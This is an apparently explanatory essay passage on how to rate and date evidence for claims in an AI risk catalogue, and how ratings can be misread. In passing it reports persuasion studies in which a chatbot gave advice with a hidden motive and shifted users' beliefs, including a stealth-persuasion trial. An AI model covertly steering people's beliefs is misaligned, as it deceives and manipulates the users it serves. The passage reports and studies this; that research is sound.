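If tracing and rating one claim takes three days, one person would need more than 23 years to rate all 1,725 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Many of the entries describe the same risk, so they don't all need separate ratings. An editor could start with the claims that laws and company policies cite most often and mark the rest "not yet rated" so that readers don't mistake them for rated claims.

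Ratings also go out of date as models change, unless a short repeat of the study shows that the old result still holds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved while a chatbot gave them everyday advice, in some cases with a hidden motive. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100 with GPT-4o, and by 15.8 when the study was repeated with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that changing the model made little difference, although the averages count movement in either direction and so don't measure successful manipulation. Each rating could carry a date by which someone has to run a similar check or withdraw the rating.

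A company could quote "low certainty" as if it meant "safe". No AI company seems to be on record as having done this with a formal rating, so the misuse is anticipated by the definitions used here, although tobacco companies did something similar with their calls for more research. The best protection is to state the direction of every rating, so that readers can tell "we don't know whether this causes harm" from "we are fairly sure that any harm is small". Only the second is reassuring. A company could also quote only the most favourable result, such as the 0.034 from Velez and colleagues' trial. That figure applies to one restrained attempt at stealth, and the 0.36 comes from the same trial. Velez and colleagues write that their findings "do not suggest that AI persuasion is harmless".

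The hardest problem is that a claim about harm to a group can get a low rating because nobody studied that group. Most participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial came from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States, and all of Velez and colleagues' participants were American voters. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, people in India changed their beliefs less but were more willing to sign a petition, spend money or take some other step. A rating based only on Western participants would not have reflected these differences.

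Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems. Experts rated this risk low, but the severity scale did not cover harm to an AI system, and some experts said they were unsure how to answer. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that it is unimportant. A catalogue can help prevent a similar misreading about harms to people by listing who took part in the studies and writing "not studied" for everyone else.
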